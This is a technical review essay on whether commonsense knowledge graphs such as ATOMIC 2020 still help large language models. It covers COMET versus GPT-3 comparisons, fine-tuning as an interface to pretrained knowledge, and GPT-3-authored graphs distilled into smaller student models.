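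Going from three examples to the five used in 2020 added only about a point, though the two figures come from separate studies. This could mean that GPT-3 had already learned all it could from examples, or that it needed dozens more to learn the finer conventions of each relation. Some of its mistakes with three examples were about these conventions. Asked how others see a person who wants to learn to swim, GPT-3 answered "a good idea", which describes the plan rather than the person. Asked what someone who notices a strange smell would want next, it wrote a full sentence about being distracted by perfume. Other mistakes look more like failures of common sense, such as giving "hammer" as the place to find a nail.

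The wording of a prompt affects the results, as does the number of examples. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-3 the phrases they had written for GPT-2 XL. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* reports that GPT-3 produced better tuples when the prompt numbered the examples, used wording that implied the relation, and replaced "PersonX" with an ordinary name. With such prompts and ten examples, the smaller Curie model reached 73.3%, about the same as the full GPT-3's 73.0% in 2020, though on a set of relations that looks easier. The 2020 score therefore reflects one prompting method, and a better method might have raised it.

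The comparison still gives some reason to think that scale helps. Da and colleagues also gave three examples to GPT-2 XL, and its acceptance rate rose only from 36.6% to 37.5%. GPT-3, treated the same way, scored 34 points higher. Whether because of its larger size, its training or both, GPT-3 could turn a few examples into plausible statements about everyday life, which GPT-2 XL could not do.

### The missing fine-tuned GPT-3

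The natural way to test whether a graph remains valuable at extreme scale is to train the extremely large model on it. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models but only prompted GPT-3, so their comparison changes the seed model, its size and the method of using the graph all at once.

A row for fine-tuned GPT-3 would probably have helped one of the paper's claims and hurt the other. If fine-tuning had raised GPT-3's score from 73% to, say, 87%, that would have been direct evidence that curated tuples benefit even the largest models, but it would also have eliminated the small model's lead. The nearest substitute is T5's 86.4%, which suggests that scores after full training cluster not far below the 91.3% for human-written tuples. But T5 has only a sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters, so extrapolating from it is a guess.

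### Relations selected for difficulty

Hwang and colleagues left out of ATOMIC 2020 what they thought language models could easily recover, so treating the result as a finding about common sense in general is somewhat circular.

The selection was reasonable for its purpose, since a graph full of statements that a pretrained model already makes would add little to that model. It was also unclear beforehand whether training would fix the weakness for heads outside the training tuples, and it largely did. But given this selection, GPT-3's worse performance on these relations does not show that it is worse at common sense.

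The average also gives the relations very unequal weight. Social relations account for 69% of the graph's tuples, and presumably for a similar share of the randomly chosen prompts, while MadeUpOf accounts for about 0.25% of the tuples. The overall lead of 11.5 points therefore mostly reflects performance in describing what people want, feel and do.

### Plausibility and coverage

The raters judged plausibility, meaning whether a given statement is likely to be true. They did not judge coverage, which is how much of what people know about a subject a model can supply. Because the test asked each model for one answer, a model that can name only a cat allergy as an obstacle to adopting a cat gets the same full marks as one that could also name the landlord and the lack of a pet shop. Nguyen and Razniewski call plausibility a necessary but only partly sufficient test of commonsense knowledge.

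Their measurements show that the two properties can rank models in opposite orders. When they trained both of the 2020 seed models on ConceptNet, BART produced the larger share of typically true statements, but its output contained only 5.3% of their collection of human-written statements, compared with 9.0% for GPT-2 XL. The same reversal occurred when they trained the models on Ascent++. Neither graph is ATOMIC 2020, so these results do not show how the models in the GPT-3 comparison would have ranked on coverage, but they are a reason not to assume that the model with the highest acceptance rate also had the highest coverage.

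The quality of a model's answers usually falls when it is asked for more of them, and a test that takes only one answer per prompt can't show this. Zhang and colleagues found that raters approved 90% of the answers from a COMET model trained on ConceptNet when it gave one answer per prompt, and 44% when it gave ten.

A plausible statement can also be too bland to be useful. Nguyen and Razniewski had raters judge salience, or how relevant a statement is to its subject. BART's advantage over GPT-2 XL disappeared on this measure: after training on ConceptNet, 63.4% of BART's statements and 63.8% of GPT-2 XL's were rated salient. GPT-2 XL listed "good" as a property of 2,615 of its 10,926 subjects, and "useful" for nearly as many. The crowdworkers who wrote the graph's HinderedBy entries were not allowed to name PersonX's death as an obstacle, but this rule didn't apply to the models, so a model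 that gave death as the obstacle every time could have scored very well on that relation.

The majority vote also hides disagreement among raters, because it counts an item as accepted even when only two of three raters accept it. Agreement among the raters of the graphs was moderate, at 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object that a single correct label treats human common sense as homogeneous, when people differ in what they find obvious. The voting rule affects all four models alike and is unlikely to have created the gap, but it makes the acceptance rate less exact than its decimal place suggests.

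### Why automatic metrics widen the gap

Hwang and colleagues also reported several automatic metrics, which compare a generated tail with the tails that people wrote. GPT-3 scored lower than both COMET models on all of them. The paper presents this as further support, but it is weak evidence because such metrics give higher scores to models that use the graph's words.

The simplest of them, BLEU-1, is the share of a model's words that also occur in the human answer, with a penalty for answers that are too short. For a test question about what PersonX wants after losing PersonY's wallet, the human answer was "to get the wallet". COMET from BART produced "to find the wallet", which scores 0.75 because three of its four words are in the human answer. COMET from GPT-2 XL produced "to apologize", which shares only "to" and scores about 0.18 after the length penalty, although most people would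 accept either answer.

Across the whole test, the automatic metrics and the human raters disagree badly. CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases, was 0.175 for GPT-3 and 0.653 for COMET from GPT-2 XL, although raters accepted the two models' answers equally often. The two COMET models had almost the same CIDEr scores, 0.653 and 0.658, but differed by 12 points in the human ratings. Da and colleagues found that, with only three examples per relation, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned T5 on all four of their automatic metrics but lost to it with human raters. Training on a million tuples teaches a model how crowdworkers phrase their answers, which raises its score on metrics based on shared wording even when it adds no knowledge.

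### Stating knowledge on request

Hwang and colleagues were more cautious about what the models know than their conclusion about scale suggests. They pointed out that COMET never saw the test heads while training on the graph, so whatever it had learned about them came from pretraining. A language model may therefore encode facts that it cannot express, and training on a graph may mainly teach it how to state what it already knows. They described this as learning an interface, and left it to later work to separate this effect from learning new facts. Da and colleagues tried to do so the following year by training models on only a few tuples.

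The same reasoning applies to GPT-3. Raters rejected about a quarter of its answers, but it may have been able to produce better ones. The 11.5-point gap is therefore the difference in how often the two systems gave an acceptable answer when asked once, with a single wording.

The finding about that ability is solid. In 2020, a model of 406 million parameters trained on an accurate graph gave an acceptable first answer to about 17 of every 20 questions of this type, while GPT-3 with five examples did so for fewer than 15. GPT-3 was far larger and was used as its developers recommended, but it had not yet made the graph redundant for this task. The experiment also shows, independently of the comparison with GPT-3, that training on tuples about some events improves answers about others. Training on the graph raised GPT-2 XL's score from 36.6% to 72.5% on heads absent from its training tuples,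 with the same pretraining and number of parameters.

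## Whether training on the graph adds facts or teaches the model to state them

COMET's good answers about held-out heads could come from pretraining or fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning teaches only an interface. In that case, the model learns what a relation such as HinderedBy means and how to format its answer, while its facts come from pretraining. But they also wrote that language models can benefit from "learning facts" from commonsense graphs, which would mean that fine-tuning adds facts the seed model lacked.

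The two accounts predict different results for a model trained on only a few tuples. If the model depends on the graph for its facts, three tuples per relation should leave it close to its untrained level, because three HinderedBy tuples about other plans contain no information about what might stop someone from adopting a cat. It should then improve steadily as tuples are added. If the model already has the facts and only needs to learn to state them, a handful of tuples should produce most of the improvement, and the next million should add little. Da and colleagues ran this test in 2021 and concluded that fine-tuning on a graph teaches an interface to knowledge from pretraining.

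### Training on 69 tuples

T5-11B fine-tuned on three randomly drawn tuples for each of ATOMIC 2020's 23 relations, 69 in all, had an acceptance rate of 75.7% on held-out heads. Training on the full graph, with about 15,600 times as many tuples, raised the rate to 86.4%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Few-Shot Commonsense Knowledge Models* (Da, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), used five tuples per relation and reported 78.6%, against 84.6% for the full graph. The gap between light and full training is 6.0 points in that version and 10.7 in the later one. The two extra tuples per relation may account for some of the difference, but the score for full training also changed by almost two points between versions, so some of it is probably noise.

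In the earlier version, T5 received only 87 weight updates (three passes through 115 tuples in batches of four), whereas Hwang and colleagues used almost 34,000 to train GPT-2 XL on the whole graph. Yet raters accepted more answers from T5 (78.6%) than from GPT-2 XL (72.5%). The choice of seed model mattered more than a million tuples did, which is hard to explain if the facts come mainly from the graph.

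GPT-3 provides cleaner evidence because its weights did not change when three examples in the prompt raised its score from 39.9% to 71.7%. Most of the improvement that training on a graph usually brings was therefore available without further training.

The case for T5 lacks a reliable baseline because Da and colleagues had no human ratings for T5-11B before fine-tuning. Its automatic score was very low, but T5 had been pretrained to fill short gaps in text, and they considered their method of getting longer tails from it a workaround. If T5 would have scored about 40% before fine-tuning, like GPT-3, then 69 tuples produced roughly three-quarters of the improvement from the full graph. The result also covers only T5. GPT-2 XL barely improved when its prompt contained three examples, so it may have needed far more tuples to learn to express its knowledge, or it may have had less knowledge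 to express.

### Model size against number of tuples

Da and colleagues also varied the size of the seed model. They scored these runs with automatic metrics because human ratings are expensive. The table gives BLEU-1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Seed model | Parameters | Tuples per relation | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 3 | 24.2 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 30 | 31.9 |
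| T5-Small | 60 million | 300 | 37.0 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 300 | 39.1 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | full graph | 48.2 |

When trained on 300 tuples per relation, T5-Small scored five points higher than a model 180 times its size trained on 30, and came within about two points of that larger model trained on 300. On its face, this supports the view that the graph supplies the facts, since a small model that absorbed little in pretraining seems to have made up for it with tuples.

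But BLEU-1 gives higher scores to answers worded like the crowdworkers', so nonsense can outscore a sensible answer. If the human answer for what a would-be singer wants next is "to take voice lessons", then "to take a nap" scores 50, because two of its four words match, and "singing classes" scores zero. A model can learn to begin such answers with "to" from a few hundred tuples, regardless of what it knows about singing.

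In the earlier version of the paper, T5-11B trained on 115 tuples scored 19.2 on CIDEr and the fully trained GPT-2 XL scored 65.3, although raters preferred T5's answers. T5-Small's 37.0 may therefore reflect good imitation of crowdworkers' phrasing, and without human ratings we can't tell how many of its answers were plausible. The safest reading of the table is that extra tuples can replace size in learning how to answer, which leaves open whether they can also replace it in knowing what to answer.

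### Shuffled prompts

A further experiment kept the tuples the same and changed how each relation was written. In the standard format, each relation appeared as a fitting English phrase, so an AtLocation question about a nail began "You are likely to find". In a second format, each relation was a new token with no prior meaning. As a control, Da and colleagues shuffled the English phrases among the relations, so tuples about locations might appear with the phrase for obstacles. Each relation kept the same shuffled phrase throughout, so a model could in principle learn the new pairings.

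With 30 tuples per relation, T5-11B scored 31.9 on BLEU-1 with the fitting phrases, 18.1 with new tokens and 15.6 with shuffled phrases. Paraphrases of the fitting phrases scored 30.5, so the exact wording hardly mattered as long as the meaning was right. Even with ten times as many tuples, the model scored only 25.2 with new tokens.

Every run had access to the same kind of tuples, and so to the same facts. The differences must come from the meanings the model had already learned for the phrases. Shuffled phrases did worse than meaningless tokens, presumably because the model first had to unlearn the ordinary sense of the words. This is good evidence for the part of the interface account that says pretraining supplies the meaning of the relations. It is weaker evidence that pretraining also supplies the tails, because a model could learn that a relation calls for an obstacle and still fail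 to name anything that hinders people from adopting cats.

The advantage of English phrases disappeared at about 3,000 tuples per relation. This explains why Bosselut and colleagues, who trained on a whole graph, had found that the format made no difference.

If fine-tuning gave a model general access to its commonsense knowledge, training on some relations should also help with others. The evidence is mixed. In the earlier version of their paper, Da and colleagues found that training on other relations helped when the model had no examples of a new one, but the benefit faded once it had 30. *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?* (Wang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) found that what models learned from graphs did not transfer to new relations. The models performed well with unseen heads but less well when the correct tail was new. The result for tails fits poorly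 with the view that fine-tuning only teaches a model to state facts it already contains, because such a model should not depend much on having seen the tail in training. What fine-tuning teaches seems to be specific to each relation and to include some information about which tails are likely.

### Measuring change in the weights

Da and colleagues also compared T5's weights before and after fine-tuning, using three measures. Take a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, and write θᵢⱼ for an entry before training and θ′ᵢⱼ for the same entry afterwards. The normalized ℓ1 distance is the average absolute change per weight:

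D = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ |θ′ᵢⱼ − θᵢⱼ|

The angular distance is the average angle between each row before training, θᵢ, and the same row afterwards, θ′ᵢ:

A = (1/m) Σᵢ arccos[ (θᵢ · θ′ᵢ) / (‖θᵢ‖ ‖θ′ᵢ‖) ]

The remaining measure describes how concentrated the change is, as the area under a curve. A smaller area means that fewer weights account for the change. One curve with this property sorts the N individual changes from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, c_N, and tracks the share of the total reached so far. Its area is approximately

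C = (1/N) Σₖ (c₁ + … + cₖ) / (c₁ + … + c_N)

A matrix with two rows shows how the measures differ. Its rows are (3, 4) and (1, 0) before training, and (6, 8) and (0, 1) afterwards. The four weights change by 3, 4, 1 and 1, so D is 9/4, or 2.25. The first row doubles in length but keeps its direction, while the second turns 90 degrees, so A is 45 degrees. The sorted changes are 1, 1, 3 and 4, which makes C about 0.47. C would have been 0.625 if all four weights had changed equally, and 0.25 if only one had changed. Most of the absolute change is in the first row, but only the second row now responds to a different input pattern.

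The attention matrices in the decoder, the half of T5 that writes the answer, changed most, and the feed-forward matrices changed least. Attention carries information between word positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and are regarded by many researchers as the model's memory for facts. This pattern would be expected if the model were learning to retrieve knowledge rather than store it. Da and colleagues compared the changes across different numbers of tuples in T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and is not the model that raters judged.

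Some feed-forward matrices in the early layers of T5-11B were exceptions, with a low average change but a high angular one, like the second row of the example. Da and colleagues acknowledged that such a matrix may still contain dimensions critical to the task. With English phrases, one feed-forward matrix in the decoder's second layer changed direction noticeably. With new tokens, one in the fourth layer did, and with shuffled phrases, no single matrix stood out.

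They also found that the average change per weight grew with model size, and that a smaller share of the feed-forward weights changed in larger models. They suggested that large models store knowledge in a less scattered way, which makes it easier to access. The measurements don't establish this, since the weights that change during training need not be the ones that store the model's older knowledge.

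The amount by which fine-tuning changes a model's weights is also a poor guide to what the model has learned. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 questions about places and ranked its weights by how much each had changed relative to its original value. Resetting the most-changed 20% undid about 92% of the total change, and accuracy rose in all five training runs, in one case by almost ten points. Resetting the most-changed 60% undid nearly 99% of the change, and accuracy fell below 2%.

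The smallest weight changes therefore contained what the model needed to answer. This may have been the format rather than the facts, because summarization and mathematics collapsed in the same way. Relative change also exaggerates movement in weights that start near zero, so these percentages do not carry over to T5. The feed-forward layers could still have learned new facts despite their small average change.

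### From few examples to prior knowledge

It has since become common to infer that a model that learns quickly already had the relevant knowledge. The general form of this inference is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the dominant view and cites evidence that about 1,000 examples are enough to turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant.

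Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis precise. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. C(T_δ | θ) is the length when the program may also use a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

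I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Training data counts as part of the program. For some tasks, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached strong performance with programs of 151 kilobytes.

The same accounting applies to the T5 experiment. At about 60 characters per tuple, 69 tuples take up 4 kilobytes, and the training portion of ATOMIC 2020 takes up about 65 megabytes. With those 4 kilobytes and a short training script, T5-11B reaches an acceptance rate of 75.7%. That is too little text to contain answers about thousands of unfamiliar heads, so whatever makes the answers acceptable must come almost entirely from the pretrained weights. Training on the full graph raises the rate to 86.4% but uses thousands of times as much text, although less may be enough to reach that rate.

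This shows where most of the information comes from, but not whether it consists of stored facts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested skills, namely mathematics, translation and instruction following. T5 could also produce a good tail without having stored the fact, either by reasoning from related knowledge or by choosing a tail that suits almost any head.

An interface does not have to be shallow, either. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that training after pretraining altered weights in the early layers and changed how the model draws on a text when processing a question about it. In some models, less of the relevant information was available at the point of answering than before this training. The experiment concerned judgments about a text in the prompt, but it gives reason to doubt that such changes are superficial, even where the underlying knowledge stays the same.

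### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A more direct approach is to find out which facts a model lacks and then try to teach them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, using questions about named entities. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of four examples, and for each set they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classified a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct (36% of the facts), and as highly known if the most probable answer was correct with all ten sets (24%). The rest fell in between.

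They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then declined. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

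If half the facts in a training set are known and half are unknown, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half and 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half. Learning a new fact lowers accuracy elsewhere by roughly as much as practice on a familiar one raises it.

After training on facts it already held but stated unreliably, the model reached 69.9% accuracy on other facts of that sort, compared with 60.1% after training only on highly known facts. No training set raised accuracy on unknown test facts above 3.2%. Fine-tuning thus made the model better at stating facts it already had, but it could rarely state facts it lacked unless they were in the training set.

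*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found the same pattern with the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. After fine-tuning, a model could give the identifiers of 5.8% of the terms absent from its fine-tuning data. These were concentrated among the 40 terms whose identifiers it had sometimes produced before fine-tuning when sampled at a high temperature. The improvement on the other 338 was negligible.

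Fine-tuning can still teach a model new facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models as many as a million invented facts about which country a place is in, and the models learned all of them. When the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a model's accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 percentage points from its peak, compared with at most four points when random codes replaced the names. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that models lose old facts quickly while learning new ones slowly, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly helps. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by restricting fine-tuning data to claims that the pretrained model can already support.

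### Separating the format from the facts

Kaplan and colleagues also trained different parts of a model separately, which is a stronger test than measuring how much each part changed. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it could not recall. The last column of the table gives accuracy on facts of the first kind that were not in the training set.

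| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | none | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model the answer format but almost no new facts, while training only the feed-forward weights taught it both. When all the weights were trained, the model learned the format in the first one or two passes through the data and the new facts after that.

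This is the best support so far for reading T5's large attention changes as an interface. But in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the attention weights as a whole still stored enough new facts to cause forgetting. The forgetting disappeared only when Kaplan and colleagues trained a single type of attention matrix and froze everything else. In a model the size of T5-11B, changes in attention could therefore include new facts.

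Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, traced such facts in more detail. They fine-tuned models on invented films and their casts, then ran the original model with selected weights swapped in from the fine-tuned one. To recall a co-star just before naming them, Gemma and Llama 3 needed attention trained on sentences of the right form, which could come from a copy of the model that had not learned the relationship in the direction tested. They also needed weights specific to the fact in the late feed-forward layers and the output projection, a matrix that passes on the results of attention. Since the output projection is part of the attention mechanism, a count of changes in "attention" can mix learning how to state facts with learning the facts themselves.

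Training a model to answer questions can even make some of its knowledge harder to express. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen only on facts it knew well, its accuracy on weakly known facts fell from about 16% to about 5%. The model presumably still held many of these facts, since it had produced them in random samples before the training. It may have learned a way of answering that works for the best-known facts but not for the rest.

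### The last 11 points

These studies concern facts about particular entities, such as the location of a town, which can't be inferred from the location of another town. A commonsense tuple can be informative about related cases, as a tuple about a landlord who forbids dogs is about cats. Fine-tuning on a graph could therefore add knowledge that transfers to held-out heads, and the question-answering experiments were designed to exclude such transfer.

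That is one possible source of the 10.7-point difference between 69 tuples and the full graph, which cut the share of answers that raters did not accept from 24.3% to 13.6%, a reduction of more than two-fifths. The model may also learn each relation's conventions better from the full graph. Three examples are enough to show that a HinderedBy answer should be an obstacle, but perhaps not that crowdworkers usually describe the obstacle to the intended plan from PersonX's side. A model trained on a million tuples also has more chances to learn which answers are safe.

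There is reason to doubt that COMET memorized much of the graph, because Hwang and colleagues trained their models for a single pass, so each tuple came up only once. Ye and colleagues found that after one pass through 1,920 facts that LLaMA-3-8B had not known, it could state only 16.6% of them. COMET probably retained individual tuples about as poorly. But a model could still learn general patterns from the graph, such as that people often lack the money for their plans, because the graph repeats these patterns in thousands of variations.

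Such patterns make it hard to tell what an acceptable tail shows about the model's knowledge. Asked what might hinder PersonX from taking a pet to the vet, T5 trained on five tuples per relation answered that PersonX doesn't have the money to pay. The model may have held that fact about vets, or it may have combined the knowledge that vets charge fees with the stock obstacle of lacking money. The control network that Hwang and colleagues trained without pretraining had an acceptance rate of 54.9%, which shows how often stock answers can be accepted.

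Present evidence suggests that most of the improvement in large seed models comes from learning to state facts they already know, and nobody has established what explains the rest. Removing a whole subject from the graph would test this better than removing tuples at random. For example, a model could be trained on every tuple except those about animals and then tested on cats. If it did as well as a model trained on the full graph, its knowledge of cats would have come from pretraining, but if it did only as well as the model trained on 69 tuples, the full-graph model would have learned about cats from the graph.

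## Large models as authors of the training graph

If most of COMET's knowledge comes from pretraining, people may not need to write the graph. A large model could write the tuples, and a smaller one could train on them. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* tested this with GPT-3. The best small model, trained on a filtered set of GPT-3's tuples, outscored both GPT-3 and the same small model trained on ATOMIC 2020.

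### Distillation through text

Knowledge distillation is an established way of compressing a large model, called the teacher, into a smaller one, called the student. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities over a fixed set of answers. If P_T(y) is the teacher's probability for answer y and P_S(y) is the student's, the loss is

H = −Σ_y P_T(y) log P_S(y)

A language model can answer with any string of words, and there are far too many strings to sum over. "Symbolic Knowledge Distillation" therefore replaces the sum with an average over text sampled from the teacher. The loss for each sampled text is −log P_S(y), the same quantity that ordinary COMET training minimizes for human-written tails. This version requires only the teacher's text, which was all GPT-3's users could get.

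Passing the knowledge on as text also lets people inspect it and remove the bad parts. The researchers wrote the filtered teacher as

P(x) ∝ P_L(x | prompt) · A(x)

Here x is a tuple, and P_L is the probability that GPT-3 produces it from a given prompt. A(x) is 1 if the critic, a classifier trained on human judgments, accepts the tuple, and 0 if not. The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1.

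Suppose GPT-3 is asked what might hinder PersonX from adopting a cat, and it gives an allergy a probability of 0.4, a landlord's ban 0.2 and "PersonX adopts a cat" 0.4. If the critic rejects the last tail, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The critic can only change the proportions of the tails that GPT-3 generates, so every tuple in the filtered graph comes from GPT-3, and human judgment affects only which tuples remain.

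### How GPT-3 wrote the graph

The researchers first had GPT-3 write new events. They chose 100 well-formed events from ATOMIC 2020, put ten randomly chosen ones into each prompt as a numbered list, and had Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version, continue it. They used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 0.9. This produced 165,000 different events, such as "X takes care of a monkey".

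The researchers then generated tails for seven relations: what PersonX intended, needed beforehand, and wants next; how PersonX feels and how others see PersonX; what happens to PersonX; and what could hinder the event. For each event and relation, GPT-3 received ten worked examples and produced ten tails. Generating all of these tails, about 12 million, with Davinci would have been too expensive, so the researchers switched to the smaller Curie. After removing duplicates and fragments, they had 6.46 million tuples. They called this graph ATOMIC-10X because it has about ten times as many tuples as ATOMIC 2020 for the same relations.

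They estimated the cost at $6,000, or about a tenth of a cent per tuple. They put the cost of having crowdworkers write the 609,000 comparable tuples in ATOMIC 2020 at $40,000, or about six cents each.

Raters accepted 78.5% of a sample from the new graph, which GPT-3 wrote, and 86.8% of a sample from the same relations in ATOMIC 2020, which people wrote. GPT-3's graph was somewhat less accurate but contained a far larger number of acceptable tuples. It was also much more accurate than TransOMCS, which software had extracted from text.

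The tenfold increase in tuples overstates the increase in content. *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) reports 874,417 different tails in ATOMIC-10X, equal to 13.5% of its tuple count, compared with 602,154 in the whole of ATOMIC 2020, equal to 48.3%. Much of the repetition is natural, because there are a limited number of words for how a person feels. The roughly one million tuples about PersonX's reactions, for example, share only about 2,000 tails.

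### The critic

To train the critic, the researchers collected human judgments on 10,000 randomly chosen tuples, with one rater per tuple. They used 8,000 for training and split the rest between validation and testing. The critic was RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model that they had first trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The critic scores each tuple, and a higher cutoff makes the filter stricter. Discarding the lowest-scoring fifth of the graph raised its acceptance rate from 78.5% to 88.4%, already higher than the human-written graph's rate. Keeping only the top 2.5 million tuples raised it to 96.4%.

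The researchers had worried that the critic would keep only safe, similar tuples. To check, they removed tuples until no two tails for the same event and relation had much wording in common. About 68% of the unfiltered graph remained, compared with 80% of the strictly filtered one. The critic had thus removed repetitive tuples at a higher rate than distinctive ones, although this test can miss tails that express the same idea in different words.

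Some of the rejected tuples contained an odd event, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". Others joined two sensible phrases that do not fit together, as in "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". To see which kind the critic detected, the researchers compared versions of it by average precision, which measures how consistently acceptable tuples rank above unacceptable ones. A random ranking scored 79.3. A version that could only assess the event and the tail separately scored 87.1, and the full critic scored 94.0. So roughly half of the improvement over random came from recognizing awkward phrases, and the other half required comparing the event with its tail.

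A critic can also make up for a weaker source. The researchers repeated the procedure with two public models, GPT-J and T5-11B, and with ATOMIC 2020, training a separate critic for each source on 1,400 judgments.

| Source of tuples | Acceptable, unfiltered | Acceptable, best half | Acceptable, best 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 (human) | 84.0% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 79.3% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
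| GPT-J | 71.7% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| T5-11B | 64.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% |

With enough filtering, the differences between authors nearly disappeared. The paper also reports that only GPT-3 approached 100% when the critic kept the best tenth, but each test set had 300 tuples, so that figure is based on 30 tuples.

### Students trained on the machine-written graph

The researchers trained GPT-2 XL for one pass on each of three versions of ATOMIC-10X. Raters then judged the tails it generated for the same 1,000 ATOMIC 2020 prompts on which GPT-3 scored 73.3%.

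| Training graph | Tuples | Graph's acceptance rate | GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| ATOMIC-10X, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| ATOMIC-10X, moderately filtered | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| ATOMIC-10X, strictly filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two models is somewhat under two percentage points. The strictly filtered graph's six-point lead over the human graph is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderately filtered graph's 1.4-point lead could be due to chance, and the unfiltered graph's 3.1-point deficit is not quite large enough to rule it out.

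This largely settles whether a very large model can supply the knowledge in a curated graph, a question the 2020 comparison left open. For these seven relations, GPT-3 could write the tuples itself, and a small model trained on them did almost as well as one trained on human-written tuples, even without a filter. GPT-3's errors in 2020 were therefore poor evidence that it lacked this kind of knowledge. Human judgment still mattered, but for filtering tuples rather than writing them. Strict filtering raised the small model's score by nine points, about three times the loss from training on GPT-3's tuples instead of human-written ones.

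The experiment does not show whether the same would hold for physical objects, the order of events and the other relations it did not cover. It also does not show whether the machine-written tuples taught GPT-2 XL new facts, taught it to state facts it already held, or both. The effect of accuracy is not fully separated from that of quantity, because the filtered graph also had four times as many tuples as the human one. But quantity alone cannot explain the result, since the 2.5 million best tuples produced a better student than all 6.5 million did.

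### Why a student can beat its teacher

GPT-2 XL, trained on exactly what GPT-3 wrote, scored five points higher than GPT-3 on the same prompts, although a student model would normally be expected to do slightly worse than its teacher. The paper guesses that training on the text removed some of GPT-3's mistakes and that the student benefited from specializing in one kind of question, but it leaves the question of why to later work.

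Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when the first guess can be right. They considered a student that imitates a group of k experts perfectly. Its probability for each answer is the average of theirs:

f(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If the student samples from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. But if it always gives its most probable answer, it in effect takes a majority vote of the experts, and random errors cancel out.

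The same holds for a single expert. Suppose the expert answers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of 30 wrong answers at random, so each wrong answer has a probability of 1%. A student that learns these probabilities will be right 70% of the time if it samples its answers, and always right if it picks the most probable one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models with 50 million parameters on the moves of human chess games. A model trained only on players rated up to 1,000 and another trained on players rated up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500 when they almost always chose their most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to less diversity in its training games.

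In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment to a knowledge graph. They replaced the names in a graph of real facts with fictional ones, so that no model could know the facts from pretraining, and simulated experts who each got some of the facts wrong. GPT-2 trained on the output of 100 experts, each with correct facts for only 20% of the graph, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, but only with greedy decoding. With ordinary sampling, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

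Majority voting fails when experts share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still surpass its sources if each expert writes mostly about what they know. For two experts a and b, the condition is

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r is how well an expert answers question x and g is the share of the training text on x that the expert wrote. In words, the better expert on a subject must tend to be the one who writes more about it. Under this condition, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew between 1% and 10% of the graph.

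They also tested whether a model could combine facts when no single expert knew all of them. This was much harder. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it exceeded 60%.

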